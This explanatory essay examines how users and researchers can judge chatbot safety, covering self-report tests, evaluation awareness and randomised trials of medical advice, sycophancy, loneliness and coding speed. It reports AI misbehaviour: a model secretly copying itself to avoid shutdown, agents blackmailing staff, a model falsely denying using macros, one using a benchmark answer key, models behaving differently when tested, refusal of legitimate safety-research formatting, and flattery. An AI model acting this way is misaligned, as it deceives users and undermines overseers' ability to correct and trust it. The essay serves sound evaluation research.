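*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a further measure by OpenAI. A specially trained model now writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns, currently suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They are meant to help when a request looks innocent on its own but worrying in light of what the person said in an earlier chat.

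In OpenAI's internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests that ran across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI does not give the rates before and after. If these are relative gains, a 50% improvement could be a rise from 40 safe responses in 100 to 60, which leaves 40 unsafe, or from 60 to 90, which leaves 10. The tests also used conversations OpenAI designed to be difficult, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

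Because of the summaries, a stranger's test can make ChatGPT look either more or less dangerous than it is for a particular person. A tester with a new account might get a full answer to an ambiguous question about medicines, while someone who had talked about suicide a few days earlier might ask the same question and get a refusal and a suggestion to call for help. Neither could learn how ChatGPT responds to the other by testing it on their own account.

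### What a single failure proves

One harmful answer proves that the product can fail in that way. More harmless answers can't change that, and only limit how often the failure is likely to happen. A single failure is much weaker evidence of how often the product fails. If one answer in 20 is harmful, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 4, using the usual 95% interval. Even that range assumes that the tester decided in advance to ask 20 questions. Someone who keeps trying until the chatbot gives a terrible answer will eventually get one if it is possible. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about automated searches for harmful behaviour, which can find examples too rare ever to come up in practice.

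Shocking screenshots on social media have the same problem, because millions of people use these products and hardly anyone posts an ordinary answer. A screenshot may also leave out the earlier messages, the user's saved memories and the name of the model, and the company may have changed the product since. It is still worth taking seriously if other people can get the same answer. Even then, it does not show that a rival chatbot is safer, since the rival may have the same fault.

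A user who finds a failure can learn more by sending the same prompt again in 10 or 20 new chats. If half the answers are bad, the fault is common for that prompt, and rewording it a few times will give some idea of whether similar questions trigger it too. If all the new answers are good, the fault is probably less common, although the product may have sent the later prompts to a different model.

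A parent who has confirmed one dangerous answer about a child's dose doesn't need to measure how often such answers occur before going back to the package leaflet or the pharmacist.

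## Asking a system what it would do, and whether it recognises a test

People who worry about AI often ask a chatbot directly whether it would harm someone, lie to its user or resist a shutdown. The chatbot usually gives a polite no, though occasionally somebody posts a reply that reads like a threat. Some researchers use a similar method. TrustLLM, a widely cited set of tests, includes a question that casts the model as a babysitter who must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained.

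Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's answers to questionnaires are poor evidence of how the same model will behave as an agent. In the tests they criticise, the researcher briefly describes a situation, usually hypothetical, and asks the model what is right or what it would do. A user who asks a chatbot "Would you ever lie to me?" is running the same kind of test.

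### From answers to actions

Psychologists consider a questionnaire about extraversion useful only if people who score high on it also behave like extraverts in daily life. Similarly, a model's answers about safety are useful only if they match what the model does when people use it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say that inferring safety from such answers requires two assumptions. The first, scaffold-generalisation, is that the answers still hold when the model works inside a scaffold. A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by feeding it information, giving it tools and carrying out its commands. The second, situation-generalisation, is that the model's behaviour carries over from one real situation to the others it will meet. If either assumption is false, a model can give excellent answers and still behave badly.

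They concentrate on scaffold-generalisation, which they think researchers have neglected, and illustrate it with the example of a model facing shutdown. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that its company will retire it tomorrow, that it has access to the company's files, and that it could secretly copy itself. It is then asked whether it will do so. In the agent version, the model receives a mix of workplace messages about lunch, fire safety and a rival laboratory, along with a cheerful email about tomorrow's software update. Nobody mentions that the update means retirement or asks for a decision. The model would have to work out for itself what the email meant and what it could do about it.

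The table sets out the four differences they describe.

| | Question put to a model | Agent at work |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A short text that states the important facts | Long streams of messages, files and web pages, mostly irrelevant |
| Output | A sentence, or a choice from a list | Many small actions, each of which may look harmless |
| Interaction | Usually one reply | Feedback after every step of a long task |
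| Internal processing | No memory of other conversations | Stored memory, and prompts that encourage planning |

The last row describes a bare model. ChatGPT already has a memory and can reason at length before answering, so testing it at home is a little closer to the agent's situation than the table suggests. The other three differences still apply.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young look for evidence that these differences matter. Models often change their answers when somebody rewords a question without changing its meaning. This is a serious problem for a model's predictions about itself, because if it gives two conflicting accounts of what it would do in the same situation, at least one must be false. They also cite studies in which models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried out the same requests when researchers set them up as agents, without using any trick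 to get round their safeguards. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

Some of their other evidence is about capability, so it has little bearing on what a model tends to do. One scaffold, for instance, raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. The refusal studies are more relevant, but they compare two responses to a request rather than a prediction with an action. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary and that nobody yet knows whether scaffold-generalisation holds. Researchers could find out by asking many models what they would do in a set of situations and then putting the same models into those situations as agents.

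Something close to the shutdown example has happened in a simulation. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers safety tests of the company's model Beam, in which another AI model simulated every tool and service. In one scenario, Beam learned that it would be shut down permanently before it could finish its job. It began copying itself to an external workspace so that the copy could finish the work, and it never disclosed this. In its written reasoning, Beam usually acknowledged beforehand that the copying was not allowed. Beam committed a clear violation in about 30% of the usable runs across a group of three scenarios, and all of those violations occurred in this scenario.

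Yet Beam never interfered with its own shutdown in the three scenarios that directly tested this. If a user had asked Beam whether it would resist a shutdown, a "no" would have matched those results but given no warning about the copying. According to its reasoning, Beam was trying to complete its task rather than to survive, and few users would think to ask about that motive. Good results can also mislead. Reflection AI found that several rival models scored zero on the copying scenario because they had not noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work.

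### What a reassuring or alarming answer is worth

An answer is strong evidence only if safe and dangerous products would tend to give different ones. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

odds of danger after the answer = odds before × (chance of this answer from a dangerous product ÷ chance of it from a safe one)

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot is dangerous, and asks it whether it would ever harm anyone. If 99% of safe chatbots and 95% of dangerous ones would say no, hearing "no" should lower the user's estimate only from 10% to 9.6%. These numbers are invented, but the real rates are probably also close together, because any developer can train a chatbot to say no.

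The same reasoning applies to alarming answers. Someone who asks a chatbot to play a machine that hates its makers will probably get a convincing speech, just as they would from a novelist. If 30% of dangerous products and 25% of safe ones would give a menacing speech in response to that request, the speech raises the estimated chance that the product is dangerous only from 10% to about 12%. An unprompted threat during a conversation about gardening would be much stronger evidence, since a safe product would hardly ever produce one.

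Leading questions can have a similar effect without any role-play. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a gap of 24 percentage points on its sycophancy scale between prompts worded as questions and other prompts. Someone who writes "I know you secretly resent us" may therefore get a different answer from someone who asks whether the chatbot resents anybody. A screenshot of the answer may leave out the leading question.

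A menacing speech can itself harm someone, such as a child or a person who is already frightened. In that case it is a fault in the product, even though it is weak evidence of what the model would do with access to a mailbox.

A system's actions in a simulated task are better evidence than its statements about what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which agents built on models from all the leading providers blackmailed company employees to avoid a shutdown, in up to 96% of cases, although the user had asked for nothing harmful. Researchers had constructed the situation, so the result does not measure how often agents would blackmail people in ordinary offices.

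A user can also watch what a chatbot does instead of asking what it would do. For example, they can ask it to summarise an attached document without attaching one. If the chatbot describes the missing document, it has made something up, and that is better evidence about its honesty than a promise to be truthful.

### How accurately models report on themselves

A model's self-report would be better evidence if the model could observe its own workings. Researchers have started to test this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers inserted the pattern for a known concept into a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, and compared the model's reports about itself with what they had inserted. In some scenarios, models noticed the insertion and correctly named the concept. They also had some ability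 to recall earlier internal states and tell them apart from text they had read.

So a model's reports about itself can be informative, but the researchers could tell only because they knew what they had put in. A home user has only the conversation, where real introspection looks the same as confabulation, a plausible account that the model has made up. The experiments also concern a model's present state. To answer "Would you ever lie to me?", a model has to predict its behaviour in situations it has not met, and it could do that badly even if it reports its present state well.

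Models also leave out things that affect their answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, describes several cases. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, it always gave one. When they added a line to its background instructions indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, it almost always gave an even number instead, and it never mentioned the reward. In another experiment, they rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model correctly reported 491 but did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer.

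In one case during training, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and falsely stated at the top of the script that it had not. The researchers warn that the model's behaviour in the odd-number test is brittle. A handful of cases is also too few to tell how often a model's account of its own work is incomplete or false.

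### Saying "this is a test" and being able to tell

Even a test that observes a model's actions instead of its words has a weakness in situation-generalisation, because models can often tell a test from ordinary use and may behave differently when they do. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The term need not imply consciousness, only that the model responds to features that distinguish tests from real work.

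A model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers measure spontaneous mentions by searching the model's answers, and its written reasoning if they can see it, for remarks about being tested. To measure the ability to recognise tests, they show the model a conversation and ask whether it came from a test. A newer approach is to look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activations.

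In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute measured whether four models mentioned being tested and whether they could recognise a test. Each model played a research assistant at an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another model simulated the users and tool results. Human reviewers found no sabotage in the cases they checked.

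A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered without reasoning first, and in 17.1% when it reasoned. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. A mention doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested, because the models often raised the possibility, carried on with the task and later wrote as though the situation were real.

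To measure how well models can recognise a test, Souly and colleagues gave them pairs of transcripts. One came from the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and the other from a simulation of the same kinds of task. Most models picked out the simulation less often than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best did so 62% of the time. But when the simulated task contained an opportunity for sabotage, the models could tell it from real use. They often described the situation as unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

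The models could therefore have recognised the test from either the setting or the task. For ordinary coding, the institute largely removed clues in the setting, such as an unconvincing user or an oddly convenient tool. But a realistic setting can't make an opportunity to sabotage safety research look ordinary, because real users seldom give a model one. Souly and colleagues accept that this complicates their finding of no sabotage, and that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

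Models are better at recognising more typical tests. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each of 12 models up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

The researchers measure each model's performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

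How well a model recognises tests depends on the tests as well as on the model, so these results are consistent with the institute's study, where recognition was close to guessing. Many of the transcripts in EvalDetectBench came from standard tests of short questions, which hardly resemble a conversation with someone who needs help. The institute, by contrast, copied the tools and workflow of a real product.

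The question itself can also affect the answer. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues had six models judge transcripts of real coding sessions, and the models called them tests about half the time. The researchers use AUROC partly because it depends only on how the scores are ranked, which doesn't change if the question raises every score equally. They can't rule out that the question raises some scores more than others, or that a model hides that it recognises a test. A model that recognises a test when asked also may not consider the possibility when nobody asks.

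Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares tests with real use without asking the model anything. Anthropic trained one copy of Claude to describe activations in writing and another to reconstruct the activations from that description, rewarding descriptions that allowed an accurate reconstruction. The researchers sampled descriptions from 50 points in each of Claude's transcripts and counted Claude as aware of a test in that transcript if at least one description referred to a test.

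By this measure, Claude showed awareness of being tested in 16% of cases in a test of whether it would take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files. It never said so in its answers. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, but under 1% for real claude.ai conversations that users had agreed could be used in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the method flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions at Anthropic, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

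The difference between tests and real use is more convincing than any individual percentage. Anthropic warns that the written descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and nobody can check them against what the model "really" believed. The researchers also counted a description that called a task consistent with SWE-bench's format as a sign of test awareness, although recognising a famous benchmark is not quite the same as suspecting that somebody is watching. But measured awareness fell when they rewrote test material to make it more realistic, as you would expect if the method detects something real.

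### Why silence about a test proves little

A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognised the test. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that do not write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour did not clearly suggest they were unaware of them. In the UK study, GPT-5 never mentioned being tested, but Souly and colleagues could not see its reasoning and it wrote little while using tools, so they had less chance of finding any such remark.

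Reflection AI compared how often Beam mentioned tests in the company's safety evaluations and in response to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The rates were similar, except for attempts to get round its safeguards, where Beam sometimes pointed out what the user was doing. This is mildly encouraging, since Beam would probably have mentioned tests more often if the evaluations had been obviously artificial. But the company cautions that a lack of remarks is not evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

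There is some direct evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they introduced reasoning about being in an evaluation.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the gap between the two settings:

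evaluation differential = rate of the behaviour in tests − rate in real use

In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and its developer claims that the rate in use will stay below 10%. If other evidence indicates that the rate is 20 percentage points higher in use than in testing, the rate in use is 25%, and the claim is false even though the test seemed to support it. More testing of the same kind would only measure the 5% more precisely.

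Recognising a test can also make a model look more capable than it is. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a case from March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model noticed that the questions were unusually specific, guessed which benchmark they came from, then found the answer key and used it.

### Whether ordinary users have an advantage

Ordinary users have one advantage over professional testers because their tasks are real. Someone who asks for help with a complaint to the council needs the letter, supplies the messy details and comes back to say that the council has replied. That conversation is an example of how the chatbot behaves in real use, so nobody has to work out whether a test result would apply outside the test.

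The advantage mostly disappears when the user starts making up questions to test the system. The questions that Li and colleagues put to their models show what can give a test away. They asked whether the conversation seemed to have emerged naturally, with spontaneous phrasing and an informal tone, and this was among the most useful questions for four of the six models whose selected questions they report. They also asked whether the requester already seemed to know what a good answer would look like, and whether a slightly wrong answer would hurt anyone. A home tester who types a tidy riddle about poison, already knows the answer and will not act on it has supplied several of these clues. "Would you resist a shutdown?" probably looks even more like a test, since few people need the answer to get something done.

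Users can avoid the problem by checking answers they have already received. They might pick ten old conversations in which they needed accurate information, before rereading the answers, and then compare the chatbot's answers with a reliable source. The chatbot could not have mistaken those questions for a test, because the user had no plan to check the answers. However, the sample is small and covers only the kinds of question the user has already asked.

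Real conversations can look like tests too. The models in the UK study treated high stakes and sensitive subjects as signs of an evaluation, and a real emergency has both. If a chatbot mistook a crisis for a test, it might be more careful because it expected someone to check its answer. Li and colleagues point out that it could also behave worse, if it assumed that nothing in a simulation has consequences. A user can't tell from the reply which of these happened, and asking "Do you think this is a test?" would only suggest the idea.

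Ordinary use sometimes confirms what a test has found. In the institute's simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that it described as inappropriate or concerning. Then, when one of the institute's researchers, who was not testing it, asked it to format some text from the study, it refused, saying that it did not want to assist with research involving deception or harmful capabilities.

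## Randomised trials with people who use AI

All the tests described so far examine the AI product, not how using it affects people. Users can't easily measure that themselves. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every night for a year doesn't know how lonely they would have been without it. Comparing users with non-users doesn't settle the question either, because the two groups may have differed from the start.

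Randomised trials get round this problem by leaving the choice to chance. Researchers assign people at random to use AI or go without it, or to use one version rather than another. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in age, health, temperament and everything else that might affect the result, including things nobody thought to measure. Any sizeable difference afterwards is then probably due to the AI:

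average effect = average outcome in the group with AI − average outcome in the group without it

Some differences between the groups will still arise by chance, so researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably consistent with the data. If the range includes zero, the trial has not shown that AI made a difference. When the outcome is how well people do a task, researchers call the difference "uplift". They use the same design to study misuse, for example by testing whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology.

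### Medical advice

A model can be capable of answering a medical question correctly and still not help the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults short descriptions of a patient's symptoms and history. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Participants chose one of five responses, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they thought relevant. Doctors had decided the correct answers beforehand.

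The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

Participants with a chatbot did worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions. Fewer than 34.5% of their responses included one, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users succeeded, for example, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. Only 43% of all choices were correct, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

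Yet the models did very well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenario and asked the same question directly.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The drop between the two columns shows the first loss of information, which occurs between the user and the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the user's first message left out important details. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Patients may not know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask questions, but these models often did not draw out the missing details.

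More information was lost between the models' replies and the users' final answers. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in about 66% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of its users' final answers included one. So in roughly 30% of conversations, if not more, the user left out a relevant condition that the model had named. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

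The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency number. The models were much worse at judging urgency than at naming conditions. Even without a human involved, they chose the right response only 56% of the time.

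Two kinds of test that don't involve human participants would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they had difficulty with different scenarios than real people did.

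The participants were not ill, and each received £2.25. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to think clearly. This makes the exact percentages uncertain, but the control group worked under the same conditions, so those conditions don't explain why the chatbot users did worse. The trial compares chatbots with what people would otherwise do at home, which is the choice most users face, and not with doctors.

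### Advice about personal conflicts

A chatbot's advice about an argument with a friend may have no correct answer to be checked against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how flattering advice affects the people who receive it. They first compared 11 models with humans and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

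The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

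The table gives the results of the live conversations. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Effect of the sycophantic chatbot | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +1.03 | +0.81 to +1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.46 | +0.27 to +0.66 |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | +0.61 | +0.33 to +0.88 |

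A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also preferred this chatbot and trusted it more. Some described it as "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view. Similarly, users in OpenAI's 2025 trial of GPT-4o liked the version that flattered them.

In one of the imagined disputes, all participants read the same reply, but the researchers told some that a human had written it and others that an AI had. Participants rated the reply lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it changed their judgement just as much.

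The trials had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The figures therefore measure the difference between the effects of endorsement and criticism, and some of that difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. In the live conversations, nobody heard the other person's side, so some participants who came away feeling more in the right may have been right. The imagined disputes are better evidence that flattery can mislead, because outsiders had already judged the person to be at fault. The effects were also larger in those disputes.

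In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts for the live study, partly so that people would have room to change their minds. A chatbot may have less influence on someone whose view of a quarrel is already fixed. The researchers also measured only what participants intended to do, so the study doesn't show whether they later apologised.

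### Loneliness and attachment

Trials of emotional effects have produced more mixed results. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

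These choices made very little difference to loneliness. After allowing for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice scored 0.03 or 0.04 points lower than people who used text, on a scale from 1 to 4. People who discussed personal topics scored 0.03 points higher than those who chose their own topics, though they were slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. On average, participants became a little less lonely over the four weeks and spent a little less time with other people. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so both changes might have come from something else, such as the holidays.

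Fang and colleagues also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Although the trial was randomised, this result doesn't establish that heavy use is harmful, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot. Someone having a bad month may well talk to it for longer.

A larger pair of trials tested whether a friendlier chatbot makes people more attached to it. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 3,534 adults in the UK. They altered the internal activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, from cold and formal to very "relationship-seeking". The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. In one trial, 2,028 people talked to one version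 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

At first, participants found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to four points. But participants grew more attached over the month, becoming sadder about ending the conversations even as they felt less and less understood. Their sadness averaged six points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "liking" and "wanting", which also occurs in some addictions. The participants were far from addicted, but they were coming to want something they enjoyed less. Four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

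*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 625 ChatGPT users in the United States. It is relevant to people who use ChatGPT mainly for work, because 84% of the participants used it most often for productivity. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the control group. The researchers gave the control group this short break to make the two experiences more alike, so that people would be less likely to drop out or guess what answers the researchers wanted.

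The two-week group became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores typically vary). If two weeks without AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The effect is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. The group's mood, general well-being and working hours did not change significantly.

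Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was slightly larger, at 0.16 standard deviations. That figure is less reliable, because 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey but only 66% of the control group did. If the people who dropped out differed between the groups, those who remained were no longer comparable. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for one day or for two weeks, and may have expected to feel better as a result.

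AI can also help with loneliness when a product is built for that purpose. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of the well-being app Flourish among American students. The trial found small benefits, including a steeper fall in loneliness. This is compatible with the ChatGPT result because Flourish uses conversation to lead students into short exercises drawn from research on well-being, whereas ChatGPT mostly gives people help they might otherwise have asked another person for.

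### Whether AI makes programmers faster

Researchers can time programming tasks to check programmers' impressions of how AI affects their speed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, did this with 16 experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone may inspect and change. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or banned AI on each of 246 tasks, in projects the developers had worked on for five years on average. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

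Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the trial they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Even at 2%, an hour's work would have taken about 61 minutes with AI, so the developers would still have been wrong to think AI had saved them time.

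By contrast, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, estimated that AI made 96 Google engineers about 21% faster on a complex task in a trial, although the confidence interval was wide. Google set the task, while METR's developers worked on their own projects and had a lot of knowledge about them that the AI lacked.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In results published in February, METR (2026) found that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, rather than more, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no difference, but METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

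METR also warns that its new estimates are unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had kept some tasks out of the trial rather than risk having to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit people. Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent did it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, found that the average speed-up could rise from about 6% to 20% under assumptions deliberately favourable to AI.

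So the 2025 trial is no longer good evidence that AI slows programmers down. It may also have understated the benefits at the time. One participant admitted in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* to holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI. That could explain part of the gap between perceived and measured speed, if developers were also thinking of work outside the trial. But the effect would have to be large to make their estimates accurate, and the developers had been just as optimistic before they started. METR's February report gives no new figures for developers' estimates of their own speed, so it doesn't show whether their judgement has improved along with the tools.

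### How well users can judge the effect on themselves

Of these trials, only METR's first directly compared a perceived effect with a measured one. Its participants were experts at the work, and each had done several tasks both with and without AI, yet on average they thought AI had helped when it had slowed them down. This may be because working with AI takes less effort, and easier work feels faster. In a later report on a survey about AI use, METR (2026) gives a more general reason to doubt such estimates, which is that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

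The other trials provide indirect evidence. In the medical trial, participants with a chatbot saw a plausible conversation and gave an answer. They could not tell from the conversation that they would have had a better chance of answering correctly with the NHS website. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot may have been right that its answers were clear and well written, but some wrongly thought it was impartial, and they had no conversation with a more critical chatbot to compare it with. Users can judge whether they like an answer, but to judge its effect they need to know what would have happened without it.

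Small effects are even harder to notice. When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 42% of responses described an improvement and another 42% described little or no change. Either answer could be accurate for the person who gave it, since the average effect was so small. A person could test this on themselves by comparing how lonely they feel on days with and without AI. But if the effect is a tenth of a standard deviation of their daily scores, they would need about 1,570 days of each kind, more than eight years in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

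People may not know how much they use AI. Two weeks after the ChatGPT trial, the two-week group reported spending less time on AI than the control group, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. The records covered only one product and about half of the participants, so they don't prove that the reports were wrong. Still, anyone wondering about their own use would do better to check their chat history than to rely on memory.

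A user can run a small trial at home to test for a large effect that is easy to measure. Someone who wants to know whether AI saves them time could write down each task, toss a coin to decide whether to use AI for it, and time themselves. They would have to accept the result even for tasks they dread doing without AI, which was a problem in METR's second trial. With 20 or 30 tasks they could detect only a large difference, given that METR's 246 tasks left an interval 37 percentage points wide, but they could still compare their impression with a measurement.

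### How far the objections weaken the results

The trials were short. The conversations about personal conflicts lasted eight rounds, and the longest of the emotional trials ran for six weeks. An effect seen after one conversation might fade, or build up as people return to the same chatbot, and Kirk and colleagues showed that both can happen at once. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a later experiment in which repeated exposure to sycophantic advice affected how satisfied people were with their social lives, so the effect of flattery probably lasts beyond the first chat. Short trials provide the weakest evidence when they find no effect, because four weeks may be too short for a friendship to lapse or a skill to decline.

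Longer studies also have problems. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion app Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being. But it was not a randomised trial, and only 439 of the 1,182 original participants completed the second survey. The researchers adjusted statistically for the missing participants, but this can't fully make up for the lack of data on their well-being.

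The age of the models matters most for programming, where one year was enough to reverse the direction of METR's estimate. It matters less for medicine, because the models used in the late-2024 trial could already name a relevant condition more than 90% of the time, so greater medical knowledge would not have fixed the main problem. A newer model that asks better questions and states its conclusion more plainly might fix it, but researchers would have to test that with real people. A model that flatters people less will do less of the harm found in the sycophancy results, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at resisting flattery.

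All the participants volunteered, and some kinds of people were less likely to volunteer than others. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair among those who took part but can't show how everyone else would have reacted. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it, who might have benefited more from a break or found it much harder. Kirk and colleagues avoided part of this problem by recruiting a sample that matched the UK population, though its members still had to agree to talk to a chatbot every weekday.

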